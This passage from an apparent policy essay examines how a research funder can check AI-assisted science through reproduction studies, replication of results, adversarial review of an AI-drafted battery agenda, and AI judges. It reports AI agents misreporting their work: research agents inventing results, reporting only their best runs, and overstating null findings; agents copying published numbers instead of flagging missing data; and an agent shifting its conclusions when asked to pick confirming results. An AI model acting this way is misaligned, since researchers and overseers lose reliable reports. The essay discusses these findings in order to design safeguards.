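Reproducing a paper's results by hand costs an average of about $365 for studies in ten leading economics journals and $750 for an article checked by the American Economic Association, according to *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026). To see whether AI could help, the Institute for Replication, a research network led by Brodeur, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams in 2024. Each team had seven hours with a published paper, its data and its code. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and "AI-led" teams had to pass everything to ChatGPT without reading the paper or the code.

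| Teams | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 94% | 1.70 |
| AI-assisted | 91% | 0.74 |
| AI-led | 37% | 0.23 |

The AI-assisted teams reproduced results about as often as the teams without AI, but they found fewer than half as many major errors, meaning errors that could affect a paper's claims. A funder that looked only at reproduction rates might conclude that AI assistance does no harm.

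The 37% is out of date, since ChatGPT then ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave newer agents 221 tasks from 54 papers. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% right, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1%. Nearly all the tasks came from materials that the researchers had already run successfully, so these figures measure the agents' performance, not the reliability of social science. The benchmark also tested only whether agents could rerun code, while people's larger advantage in 2024 was in noticing errors in it.

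The figures are much lower for papers that weren't selected in this way. Qazinform reports that SAI Labs used agents to check machine learning papers. Of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34. Some of the failures may be due to the agents rather than the papers.

An agent that can see the published answer is a less independent check. In ten of the tasks set by Alizadeh and colleagues, missing data or code made reproduction impossible, and the correct response was to report this. Claude Code and Codex always did so when they had only the data and code. When they also had the paper, Claude Code did so 63.3% of the time and Codex 90%, because the agents tended to take the expected number from the text. The staff should therefore withhold the published results from an agent until it has submitted its own.

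Withholding the original code as well forces the agent to make its own choices. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild the analyses of 48 social science papers that people had already found to be reproducible. The three best agents got the direction of the effect right more than 85% of the time, and their estimates fell within the 95% confidence intervals more than 70% of the time. Exact matches are much rarer, and a mismatch is hard to interpret. If researchers don't report how they treated missing answers, for example, two reasonable analysts can get different numbers.

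An analysis can also match a published result by coincidence. *ИИ может найти нужные данные в научной статье, выполнить расчёты* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports a test in which researchers ran 12 versions of an astronomical analysis on the same data. The estimates ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one version matched the published value of about 2.70. The original paper stated the correction needed to reach that value, but the AI agents didn't recognise its importance until the 12 results revealed it. An agent that happened to run only the matching version would have seemed to understand the paper.

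Reanalysis is most informative when analysts make different choices, so AI systems that all made the same ones would undermine it. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested for this by asking whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question 73 human teams had already studied using shared data. They ran newer versions of Claude Code and Codex 20 times each and compared them with 20 of the human teams. The human teams tried 16 statistical models on average, Codex 18 and Claude Code 53. On most outcomes the agents' estimates were close to the human teams', and the majority were indistinguishable from zero.

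The paper concludes that Codex matched the human teams' diversity and Claude Code exceeded it, but its figures on overlap are less encouraging. A typical pair of Codex's models shared 70% of their methodological choices, compared with about 45% for a typical pair of human models. The two agents' models also resembled each other (55%) more than either agent's resembled the human ones (38% and 45%). Both agents tried a narrower range of countries than people did. Twenty runs of an agent may therefore include many analyses and still omit a choice that several human teams would have made.

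The agents' conclusions were easier to influence than their estimates. Telling an agent that it believed immigration reduced support for social policy had little effect on either. But when the researchers told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, the share of Claude Code runs that declared it supported rose from 10% to 90%, while the estimates barely changed. For Codex, the share rose only from 15% to 25%. Only two of Claude Code's 20 conclusions cited a rule it had set beforehand for what would count as support, compared with ten under the neutral instructions. The experiment covers one question and two agents, and nobody gave human teams the same instruction, so they might have complied as well.

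The battery funder can fix this by writing the decision rule before the analysis and having its staff apply the rule to the agent's numbers, regardless of the agent's written conclusion. The staff should also keep the instructions given to the agent, since a slanted request may not be detectable from the estimates.

The staff also need to decide who plans the reanalysis. Kleidermacher, Windt and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI*, repeated an agent's analysis of physics data and found that the runs differed mainly in their research plans and less in the calculations that followed. If the staff give every run the same plan, agreement will mostly show that the calculation is stable. To test whether the conclusion depends on the plan, they should have several people and several different AI systems each write one.

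### Repeating what the field has dropped

Replication tests existing claims, so the battery funder could replicate the findings of all 40 projects without learning that it had neglected recycling.

Most replication projects also check only positive findings. Tyner and colleagues excluded qualitative research and papers that claimed a null result. This is a sensible way to find false positives, but it doesn't find ideas that were wrongly dismissed. In Zollman's example of the two treatments, the community abandons the better one because of misleading results that nobody rechecks.

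A funder can partly correct this by paying for new tests of a random sample of null results and abandoned directions. Most will have been rightly set aside. Of the 1,000 hypotheses in the earlier example, 875 would produce a null result, and only 20 of those hypotheses, or about one in 44, would be true. If the experiments had been small, with a power of 20%, 935 hypotheses would produce a null result and 80 of them, or about one in 12, would be true. The funder should therefore sample more heavily from weak tests, and most heavily from directions that a laboratory dropped without testing, perhaps because an AI system ranked them low. In the cancer project, 12 of 15 null effects replicated, but a sample of 15 is too small to give a reliable rate for other fields.

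The staff need a list to sample from. Grant holders could register each line of work when they start it and record why they stopped, and the funder could add rejected applications and questions deleted from drafts of the agenda. AI agents should keep complete logs, because their reports can omit failures. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* describes tests by Nihar Shah and colleagues in which two research agents invented results when experiments went badly, or ran an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome. Shah's team wants logs of what an agent tried, what failed and what it reported.

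An agent's claim that something doesn't work also needs checking. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports on a study of 936 AI agents that each carried out a research project. The study found that the agents often overstated null findings when the evaluation relied on the manuscript alone. Running the code and data exposed flaws that AI reviewers missed when they read only the text.

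The draw should be random within each group, because reviewers who picked the most promising entries would tend to repeat the judgement that got the others dropped. The new test should also use a different method where possible. For example, repeating Eddy Palmer's search for stomach bacteria with the same stain would have produced another null result.

If the staff sample ten entries a year and 5% of the list was wrongly dropped, they have a 40% chance of finding at least one such entry in a year. If they find none in 30 draws, they can be fairly confident that the true rate is below about 10%, but not that it is zero. They could also record whether people or an AI system had recommended stopping work on each entry. If six of 30 AI-rejected directions proved worth pursuing and none of 30 human-rejected ones did, the staff would have good reason to run matched-pair tests on the system, though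 a smaller difference could easily be due to chance.

To limit the cost, the funder could fund a short pilot for each entry and give full grants only to those that do well. But a sample can't include a direction that nobody wrote down. AI systems seldom propose null hypotheses, for instance, so a list drawn from their logs will contain few abandoned tests of whether the popular coating works.

### Choosing what to replicate

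The funder can't afford to repeat everything, so it should start with the results on which most of its spending depends. Suppose 12 projects, worth $6 million, assume that the new ceramic conducts as well as its discoverers claimed. As in the earlier example, the claim has a 64% chance of being true, which leaves a 36% chance that it is false. If an independent replication would expose a false claim 95% of the time, it would prevent the funder from spending an average of about $2.1 million on a false premise. If the replication shared the original's flaw and exposed it only half the time, it would prevent about $1.1 million of that spending. For a claim that matters to a single $500,000 project, even an independent replication would save about $170,000, which may be less than it costs. These figures are somewhat too high, because the replication would sometimes fail for a true claim and the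 funder would have to pay for another test.

The staff should find out how many separate measurements support a claim. Thirty papers may cite the same conductivity value, and five AI systems may repeat it, even though all of them depend on one set of pellets. Such a claim looks secure, but it is the most useful to test again. The staff should give less weight to how surprising a result is, because a shared error often looks like common knowledge.

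People with an interest in the outcome may also try to choose whose work gets checked. Roger Pielke Jr's *The Coming Replication Revolution* describes an anonymous, AI-assisted audit of 138 papers by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, whose estimates of wealth concentration support their case for taxing the rich. The audit listed 147 serious problems but none that overturned a core result outright. Zucman called it an "AI hit job" and pointed out that it appeared six days before Californians were to vote on a wealth tax. Even if every criticism is correct, readers don't know how many problems the same method would find in the work of economists on the other side.

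The battery funder would create the same distortion if it checked only the papers that question the popular coating. It should publish in advance its rule for choosing which papers to replicate, and pick some of them, perhaps a fifth, at random. The random sample would also let the funder estimate how often its results fail to replicate in general, which it can't do from the high-stakes papers alone.

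The second team should have no financial or career interest in the result. It may still have to talk to the original researchers, as the cancer project did, because papers omit practical details. Tyner and colleagues had independent reviewers assess each plan before the work began, along with an original author where one agreed. This review makes a replication less likely to fail through poor technique, but an original author may also pass on the habit that caused the error. For the ceramic, the funder could let the original researchers advise on pressing the powder and have somebody else choose the shape of the pellet.

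### How a duty to replicate can narrow research

Replication favours studies that are easy to replicate. Of 1,500 papers eligible for replication in SCORE, Tyner and colleagues started work on 198 and finished 164. Feasibility within the available time and budget was the main influence on which ones they attempted. Psychology made up 24.6% of the eligible papers and 35.4% of the completed ones, while political science's share fell from 14.1% to 9.1%.

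In a replication project, favouring results that are easy to repeat only skews the sample. If a funder required every grant holder to have a result replicated before renewal, it could change what people study. A second laboratory can repeat a conductivity measurement in days, but a test of battery ageing may take longer than the grant itself. Applicants would reasonably move towards conductivity, so a rule meant to guard against shared error would strengthen the pull towards topics with plentiful data. AI reanalysis would add to this, since an agent can check a result with public data and code overnight but can't make a sample or run a cell for three years until it fails.

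The funder can avoid much of this by requiring replication before it relies on a result, instead of as a condition of grants. It would pay for the replication from a central budget and leave exploratory projects alone. It could reserve part of that budget for slow or expensive topics. In ageing research, it could have two laboratories start the same test at the same time, so that the replication finishes with the original.

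The funder should also not set a target for the share of results that replicate. Tyner and colleagues note that nobody knows the best rate, and that research on unlikely possibilities will produce many false leads and an occasional large reward. If 95% of the results randomly chosen for replication held up, that could mean the measurements were excellent, or that applicants had stopped proposing work whose outcome they couldn't predict.

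## Reviewing AI-produced research agendas adversarially

Replication can show that a project got the wrong answer, but the funder needs adversarial review of the agenda itself to learn that it should have asked a different question. Suppose the battery funder's AI system has drafted next year's agenda of 40 projects, with 28 on ionic conductivity, 8 on the contact between electrolyte and electrode, and 4 on ageing. None covers recycling or whether a factory could make the materials. An ordinary reviewer, who judges each proposal on its own merits, might approve all 40.

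### The procedure on the battery agenda

Before they see the AI draft, six reviewers each divide the 40 projects among topics on their own. The staff keep dated copies so that nobody can later claim to have agreed with the AI draft all along. Some reviewers, such as an engineer from a battery factory, should come from outside conductivity research. All of them need to be able to divide the projects without AI, so the review depends on the expertise that an AI-free channel maintains.

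The reviewers then obtain the prompts behind the AI draft, the sources the system read and the options that it or the staff rejected. The prompt asked for the questions "most likely to improve electrolyte performance", and only six of the 200 papers the system retrieved were about manufacture. The system still produced 11 questions on manufacture among its first 300, but the staff had added a filter to remove questions without a published baseline figure, and it deleted all 11. Another company's AI system would have left the same gap, because the staff's filter caused it. Rerunning the system without the filter is a better check than asking it why it omitted manufacture, since it can write a plausible explanation unrelated to how it made the list. If the reviewers can't find the cause in the logs, the staff can use matched-pair tests.

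Next, an assigned opponent argues for the omitted questions. She has to name the projects she would add and drop, because everyone could otherwise agree that manufacturing matters without changing the agenda. She asks for eight projects on manufacturing, including one on whether a factory can roll a sulfide into thin sheets without cracking it. To pay for them, she would drop eight conductivity projects that make small changes to the same ceramic. She also works through the staff's list of topics that have disappeared from applications and finds recycling, which none of the six reviewers had included.

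The people who drafted the agenda reply to each point in writing. They either accept it or give a reason for rejecting it, and they say what evidence would change their minds. Here they reasonably argue that research on manufacture is premature until somebody finds a material worth making. The opponent replies that some materials can never be made outside a laboratory, so it would help to know which ones before spending $14 million studying how well they conduct.

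Finally, someone with authority over the funding, who should have neither drafted the agenda nor argued against it, decides and records why. The funder's director agrees that much of the manufacturing work can wait, but not the part that could rule out a whole family of materials.

| Topic | Projects in the AI draft | Reviewers' average before seeing it | Director's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductivity | 28 | 17 | 20 |
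| Contact with the electrode | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Ageing | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Manufacture | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Recycling | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The reviewers' average shows how far the AI draft lies from what informed people would have written without it. The average isn't the right answer, and the director was free to depart from it. Recording the reasons lets staff check them later. If two of the five manufacturing projects rule out a material that the conductivity projects are studying, next year's staff will know that "premature" was a bad reason.

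### Assigned and sincere dissent

Researchers have compared two forms of assigned opposition since the 1970s. A devil's advocate attacks the proposed plan, whereas in dialectical inquiry the opponent also offers a rival plan, as the battery funder's opponent did. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), a 1990 meta-analysis of the experiments by the management researcher Charles Schwenk found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision* that both techniques had worked better than following expert advice without any conflict.

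These comparisons show that assigned opposition is better than none, but it seems to be worse than sincere dissent. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups that contained a sincere dissenter with groups that contained a devil's advocate on the number and quality of the solutions they produced. There were three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion the group didn't know, one known to disagree with the assigned position and one known to agree with it. The sincere dissenter had a better effect than all three. In an earlier experiment, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view, which may explain the difference.

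Surprisingly, even an advocate who was known to believe the assigned position did worse, apparently because playing the role weakened the effect of holding the opinion. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that sincere disagreement stimulates other people's thinking, and that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending. Organisations still prefer pretended dissent. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) observes that people want the benefits of dissent without the conflict and dislike that come with it.

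A second research group reached a similar conclusion. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three and studied whether they looked mainly for information that supported the option they already favoured. Groups whose members started with different preferences avoided this better than groups that used a devil's advocate. Differences in confidence seemed to explain part of the result.

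The battery funder can use these findings to pick the opponent. The six drafts show who sincerely disagrees with the AI agenda, so the staff can choose the reviewer who gave manufacture the most projects and let her argue for her own draft under her own name. They shouldn't introduce her as the devil's advocate. If all six drafts resemble the AI's, the staff should look for a dissenter elsewhere, perhaps in a factory or among rejected applicants. They should ask someone to play the dissenter only if they can't find a real one.

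De Dreu and Weingart pooled studies of work teams and found that those with more disagreement about their tasks tended to perform worse. Teams may argue because they are failing, so this doesn't show that disagreement caused the poor performance, but it is a reason to confine the dispute to one stage and end it with a decision. The experiments on dissent also used short group exercises. Nobody has tested sincere and assigned opponents on a research agenda, where it may take ten years to learn who was right.

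### Team B and the choice of opponents

Reviewers who sincerely believe their criticism can also ruin a review. In 1976 the CIA let outsiders challenge its estimates of Soviet military strength, after members of a presidential advisory board complained that the estimates were too mild. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the best-known panel, usually called Team B. Its members saw the same secret intelligence as the CIA's analysts, but nearly all already thought the agency underestimated the Soviet threat.

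They concluded that it did. They found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, but suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one anyway. They expected about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was less than half that. Their conclusions leaked to the press within weeks, and opponents of arms control used them to support their case. A Senate committee later criticised the exercise for drawing the panel from one side of the debate. Pipes continued to defend it, arguing that the CIA had wrongly assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did.

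Whatever the merits of that argument, the review's design made it hard for the panel to reach any other conclusion. Both those who pressed for the review and those who carried it out thought the estimates were too low. When Team B treated missing evidence as a sign of concealment, no finding could have counted against its view.

The battery funder could make the same mistake if a company that sells factory equipment nominated the opponent. She might sincerely believe in manufacturing research and still push the agenda towards her sponsor's machines. The funder should choose the opponent itself and require her to declare her interests. It should also hold her to the same standard of evidence as the drafters, so that a lack of published work on manufacturing counts as a gap in knowledge, not as proof that the field is promising but neglected. If there are two opponents with different priorities,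 such as manufacturing and polymers, each has a reason to point out weaknesses in the other's case.

### Agreeing in advance what would settle a dispute

In an *adversarial collaboration*, opponents design a test together and agree beforehand what each possible result would mean. The Cogitate Consortium, an international group of neuroscientists, did this for two theories of consciousness and published its main results in *Nature* in 2025. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, and its supporters locate consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain's cortex. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it through a wide network that includes the front of the cortex.

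Supporters of integrated information theory and the workspace theory committed in writing to predictions on which they differed. Researchers who favoured neither theory then showed images to 256 people while recording their brain activity with three techniques. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw an image, but they did not. The workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front when the image disappeared, and the researchers mostly failed to find that either.

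Neither side gave up its theory, and supporters of each questioned how much weight the failed predictions should carry. After the consortium announced its first results in 2023, more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience and objecting to news coverage that presented it as a leading theory. The project took about seven years and cost roughly $5 million, a quarter of the battery funder's annual budget.

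A funder that sets its agenda every year can't wait seven years for a result, but it can still use written predictions. The opponent and the drafters disagree about whether research on manufacture is premature, and part of that dispute is testable. They could agree that if a pilot factory line can't roll the leading sulfide into sheets without the material losing half its conductivity, next year's agenda will move four more projects to manufacture. If it can, the opponent will drop that request. The Cogitate experience suggests that the loser may still not be persuaded, but this matters less for a funder than for a science, because the director can act on the result anyway.

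### Human reviewers can narrow an agenda too

Six people can write separate drafts and still omit the same things, as the battery reviewers did with recycling. The best evidence on what scientists like in an idea comes from Evans's survey of 6,749 scientists. The researchers took the puzzle and background from each of 121,640 recent papers, left out the paper's own hypotheses, and asked 26 language models to propose some. They sent each author five of the most distinct proposals. The authors rated each proposal's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and their own willingness to adopt it, which produced 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

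Scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for how good the scientists thought each idea was. The researchers estimated that a 0.2 increase in the similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1 for most texts, raised willingness to adopt an idea about as much as a 0.8-point increase on the nine-point probability scale. Scientists also rated familiar ideas as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel. Probability affected their willingness to adopt an idea about two and a half times as much as novelty did.

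Some of this may be good judgment. The authors had chosen their own hypotheses after long study, so an AI idea close to one of them may have been more likely to work. But if a funder recruits six conductivity specialists as reviewers, they will find an agenda full of conductivity projects plausible, and even careful reviewers can end up with an agenda that omits manufacture. Writing their own drafts first won't help if all six have the same training. Career stage may also matter, because senior scientists in the study were less willing to adopt AI ideas even though they didn't rate them any worse.

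The same study suggests that the opponent should check the AI draft for missing null hypotheses. The funder should use a reasoning model for drafting, since those produced a wider range of hypotheses, but that won't make up for the shortage of null hypotheses. Even two research agents that could search the web rarely proposed one. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Until somebody shows that they do, the opponent should add at least one question that the AI draft is unlikely to contain, such as whether the popular coating has any effect.

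### How well a high rating predicts a good result

The review ends in a judgment about which questions deserve funding, which people are not very good at making from proposals alone. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had 49 natural language processing researchers each write a research proposal and had an AI agent write proposals on the same topics. A group of 79 researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing which ones the AI had written. They rated the AI ideas as more novel, at 5.6 out of 10 compared with 4.8 for the human ideas. The human ideas were probably not the writers' best, since 37 of the 49 writers came up with theirs on the spot.

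Reviewers of the same idea often disagreed. Si and colleagues split them into two groups and checked whether one group's ratings could predict which ideas the other would place in the top or bottom quarter. The predictions were right 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At two machine learning conferences, where reviewers see finished papers, the comparable figures were 66% and 71.9%.

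The reviewers' overall scores closely followed how exciting and novel they found an idea, but had almost no relationship with feasibility (a correlation of about 0.1). This should concern the battery funder, because feasibility includes whether a factory can make a material. Reviewers who give each proposal a single overall score could overlook this, so the form should include a separate question about it.

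A year later, the team tested how reliable the ratings were in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025). Each of 43 researchers carried out a randomly assigned idea; 19 of the ideas came from humans and 24 from AI. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and could change details of the experiments but not the central method. Other researchers then reviewed the finished projects, again without knowing which ideas came from AI.

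| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure. They finished behind the human ideas, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. The drop in the AI ideas' scores was larger and is clearer. Once reviewers could see results, they noticed weak comparisons, high computing costs and methods that didn't work. Six AI proposals had promised studies with human experts or native speakers that proved too expensive, but leaving those six out didn't change the conclusion.

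Chance probably exaggerated the fall. The AI ideas in the second study started with an average effectiveness score of 6.0, compared with about 5.5 for all AI ideas in the 2024 study, while the human ideas started slightly below the average for all human ideas. Unusually high or low scores tend to move back towards the average when measured again. If both groups had started at their 2024 averages, the AI ideas would still have lost about 1.1 points more than the human ones, compared with the 1.8 points the second study reports.

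In most cases, ratings before the work began were only weakly related to ratings afterwards. The AI ideas that had seemed most exciting beforehand even tended to be rated less exciting afterwards. All the projects were about prompting language models, and the AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. Results in battery research could be easier or harder to predict, but it is hard to see why reviewers would do better with three years' work on a ceramic than with 103 hours' work on a prompt.

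The director should therefore expect the review to reveal that an agenda has no projects on manufacture, which takes only reading and counting, but not to predict reliably which proposed manufacturing projects will succeed. When the opponent and the drafters disagree about which questions are promising, small trials are a better use of money than more argument. Ten pilots at $50,000 each would cost as much as one ordinary project.

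### AI critics and AI judges

A second AI system could write objections to the agenda in minutes, and another could score every question on it. AI critics are useful for work that doesn't require an independent view, such as finding citations that don't support a claim or projects that overlap. They are less likely to notice the lack of manufacturing projects, because little of what manufacturers know about sulfides is published. Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, which adds to this concern. If the opponent wants help from an AI critic, she should write her own objections first.

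The AI systems that researchers have tested agree only weakly with experts when judging ideas. Evans's group had three models rate the same hypotheses as the scientists, and no correlation with the scientists' ratings exceeded 0.35 on any quality. The models gave nearly everything a score slightly above the middle. They did better when comparing two ideas, choosing the same one as the scientist 53% to 61% of the time, but rewording the question without altering its meaning could change their choice. In the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, the best AI judge matched the reviewers' verdicts 53.3% of the time and the worst 43.3%.

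Human reviewers often disagree with each other too. Evans's group found that, across more than 26,000 conference submissions, two reviewers preferred the same paper 61% of the time, about as often as the better AI judges agreed with scientists when judging ideas. The two tasks differ, but a funder shouldn't reject AI judges merely because they agree poorly with experts.

A stronger reason for caution is that a single judge makes the same kind of mistake on every proposal, whereas six reviewers with different training will make some mistakes that cancel out. Si and colleagues also argue that even if an AI judge agreed with people as often as they agree with each other, it might be relying on misleading cues, so its judgments could be consistent but wrong.

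Developers can train a judge to agree better with scientists. Evans's group trained a fairly small model on the scientists' ratings. On pairs of biology ideas it had not seen, the model picked the one that the scientist rated higher 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. Those scientists tend to find familiar ideas more feasible, so the model may have learned some of that preference. The researchers think a model can capture scientists' current taste, but they think capturing how that taste changes is much harder.

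Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a judge on popularity instead. Using 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, they rewarded a model for predicting from the titles and abstracts which paper had more citations. Their best version was right 82.7% of the time on papers from the same period as its training data, compared with 81.6% for GPT-5.4, which didn't have this training. Their model was about as accurate on papers from 2025, after the training period, and also did well at predicting which papers conference reviewers had scored higher.

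Models thus seem to predict citations far better than expert opinions of an idea. The comparison isn't quite fair, because two papers with very different citation counts are easier to tell apart than two hypotheses about the same puzzle. Still, the battery funder doesn't need an accurate citation forecast. A paper on a growing topic has more later papers to cite it, so a judge that learns from citations can score well partly by favouring topics that are already growing. Tong and colleagues found that training still helped when they compared papers on closely matched topics, so the judge had learned more than to favour growing topics. But when it ranks a conductivity project against a manufacturing one, nothing prevents it from using how many people work on each topic.

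The risk grows when developers use such a judge to train the system that proposes ideas. Tong and colleagues did this by rewarding a second model whenever the judge preferred its proposals. A panel of three other language models then chose its ideas over the untrained version's about 80% of the time. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so the result shows only that AI judges preferred them. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that citations undervalue work whose importance takes years to emerge. An idea generator trained this way could give the battery funder 40 questions that are all likely to be popular, and a judge with the same training would approve them.

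Before relying on an AI judge, the funder can test whether it recognizes good proposals that reviewers dismissed. Staff could mix 30 old proposals that reviewers dismissed but later research vindicated with 30 that failed, then remove dates and names. A judge that ranks the vindicated proposals no higher than the failures shouldn't have a vote on neglected questions. The judge's training data may include accounts of the successes, so a good score would be weaker evidence than a bad one.

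### What the review costs

The most obvious expense is expert time. Six reviewers who each spend a day on their drafts use 48 hours. The opponent might need 60 hours to study the records and write her case, and the drafters might need 24 hours to reply. A half-day meeting of ten people adds 40. At $150 an hour, the total of 172 hours costs about $26,000, or 0.13% of the budget. Finding suitable people is a bigger problem than paying them, since a small field may have only a handful of specialists with no stake in the outcome.

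Testing ideas by carrying them out costs more than reviewing them. In their 2025 study, Si and colleagues paid participants roughly $120,000 in total, for projects that needed only a computer. Reviewing a proposal took about half an hour, while executing one took more than 100 hours. Funders therefore rely on ratings even though ratings predict so little, and the battery funder should keep pilots for questions that are both expensive and disputed.

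Delay could be worse than either, because laboratories can't hire until they have their grants. Experiments on assigned opposition give some idea of how a review's design affects delay. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate identified better assumptions than groups that used dialectical inquiry, but took longer to produce a plan. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) found that middle managers needed less time once they had practised.

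The AI draft of the battery agenda and the reviewers' average have 29 projects in common: 17 on conductivity, 8 on contact with the electrode and 4 on ageing. The funder can start those immediately and hold back only the $5.5 million for the other 11.

People also resent losing an argument. In Schweiger and colleagues' experiment, groups with structured opposition made better decisions than groups that sought consensus, but their members accepted the decisions less readily. Battery researchers whose projects the director cut may also be reluctant to accept the decision, and some of them will be next year's reviewers. It may help to give them written reasons and to have the opponent criticise the agenda as a whole instead of naming particular laboratories.

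An opponent assigned to object will always find an objection. If she raises 40, the drafters will answer the easy ones and the director will stop reading. The staff could limit her to five, each stating what the proposed change would cost and which project to cut. They should never base her pay on how many of her changes are adopted, and they should let her report that the agenda is sound.

When a review leaves an agenda unchanged, it is hard to tell whether the agenda was good or the review has become a formality. The funder's staff can test the review by taking an earlier agenda, deleting two topics that specialists agree belonged there, and giving it to reviewers who have not seen the original. If the reviewers restore neither topic, the funder should replace the reviewers or change the procedure before trusting a review of the next AI draft.

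## Choosing a combination and paying for it

An adversarial review can put manufacturing back on the battery funder's agenda, but it won't correct an inflated conductivity value or teach anyone to read a curve. The funder therefore needs several safeguards, and to choose them it has to know which failures each one doesn't address.

| Failure | Several AI systems | AI-free channel | Independent replication | Adversarial review |
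|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Guards in part, if staff keep every question instead of voting | Guards, if people write their questions before seeing AI output | Does not guard, because it tests only claims somebody has made | Guards in part, if the reviewers have different training |
| Data pull | Does not guard, because every system works best where data are plentiful | Guards, if it reserves grants for topics with little data | Does not guard, and makes it worse if renewal depends on replication | Guards in part, if the director moves money to those topics |
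| Shared error | Guards in part, if the systems err on different cases | Does not guard, unless people take new measurements | Guards, if the new test uses another method | Guards in part, if a reviewer knows which published values are doubtful |
| Directional suppression | Guards in part, if the owners have different rules and interests | Guards in part, if people trained in the missing direction apply | Guards in part, if staff also retest a random sample of dropped directions | Guards in part, if reviewers see the prompts and the rejected options |
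| Loss of expertise | Does not guard, because comparing AI answers is poor practice for doing the work | Guards, if people also analyse and interpret results unaided | Guards in part, if junior staff do the measurements | Guards in part, but only for the few who draft agendas |

Agreement among leading AI systems adds little evidence, so using several of them protects against shared error less than people often assume. People also overestimate how much the AI-free channel protects against it. A chemist who works without AI offers a second opinion only on which question to ask.

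A high replication rate can make a narrow field look healthy, because the rate covers only the questions that somebody studied. Adversarial review uses expertise much faster than it creates it. For example, six experts close to retirement could review the agenda very well every year until they left, and then nobody would be able to replace them.

### How safeguards fail together

Suppose a second laboratory repeats the conductivity measurement, but lets an AI system choose the shape of the pellet and analyse the curve. The adversarial reviewers then ask the same system whether the result is plausible. If the system learned from papers with inflated values, it can lead the laboratory to repeat the mistake and the reviewers to accept it. The funder will then record that the claim passed an independent replication and an adversarial review, even though both relied on the same system.

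Lost skills can also disable several safeguards at once. Reviewers who can't divide 40 projects among topics without AI will produce drafts much like the AI's, and a replication team that can't recognise a badly shaped curve will confirm it. Both groups will still submit their reports on time, so the problem won't show in the paperwork.

An AI-free channel can fail if its panel relies on AI reviews, which would tend to reward applicants who secretly used AI to write their proposals. The closest evidence comes from reviews of research papers. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers preferred papers written by AI, and that scores for human-written papers rose as AI polished more of the text. *Style over Substance?* (2026) also found that wording can change an AI system's review when the research stays the same.

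*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that fully AI-generated reviews inflated the ratings of weak papers and gave little information about quality. It found no special leniency towards AI-aided papers in these reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) also found that AI reviews were generous. Of 50 reviews by a Llama model, 47 contained phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution", compared with 44 of 192 human reviews. Reviews like these would do little to help the battery panel choose which eight of its 60 proposals to fund.

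Limited AI use by human reviewers seems to do much less harm. In 2026, the machine learning conference ICML ran a randomised trial comparing a ban on AI with a policy allowing some use. According to *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), the permissive policy made reviews 5.5–7% longer and left scores and decisions almost unchanged. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes an earlier analysis of reviews at another conference, ICLR. In that analysis, AI-assisted reviews gave scores only about 0.14 higher than human reviews of the same paper.

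Average scores can't show whether reviewers are raising the same objections, though. *Twice-Told Critiques* cites a study of a management journal in which AI-generated reviews covered a narrower range of topics. If six battery reviewers use the same AI assistant, the director may receive the same objection six times and mistake it for a consensus.

### Checking for shared dependence

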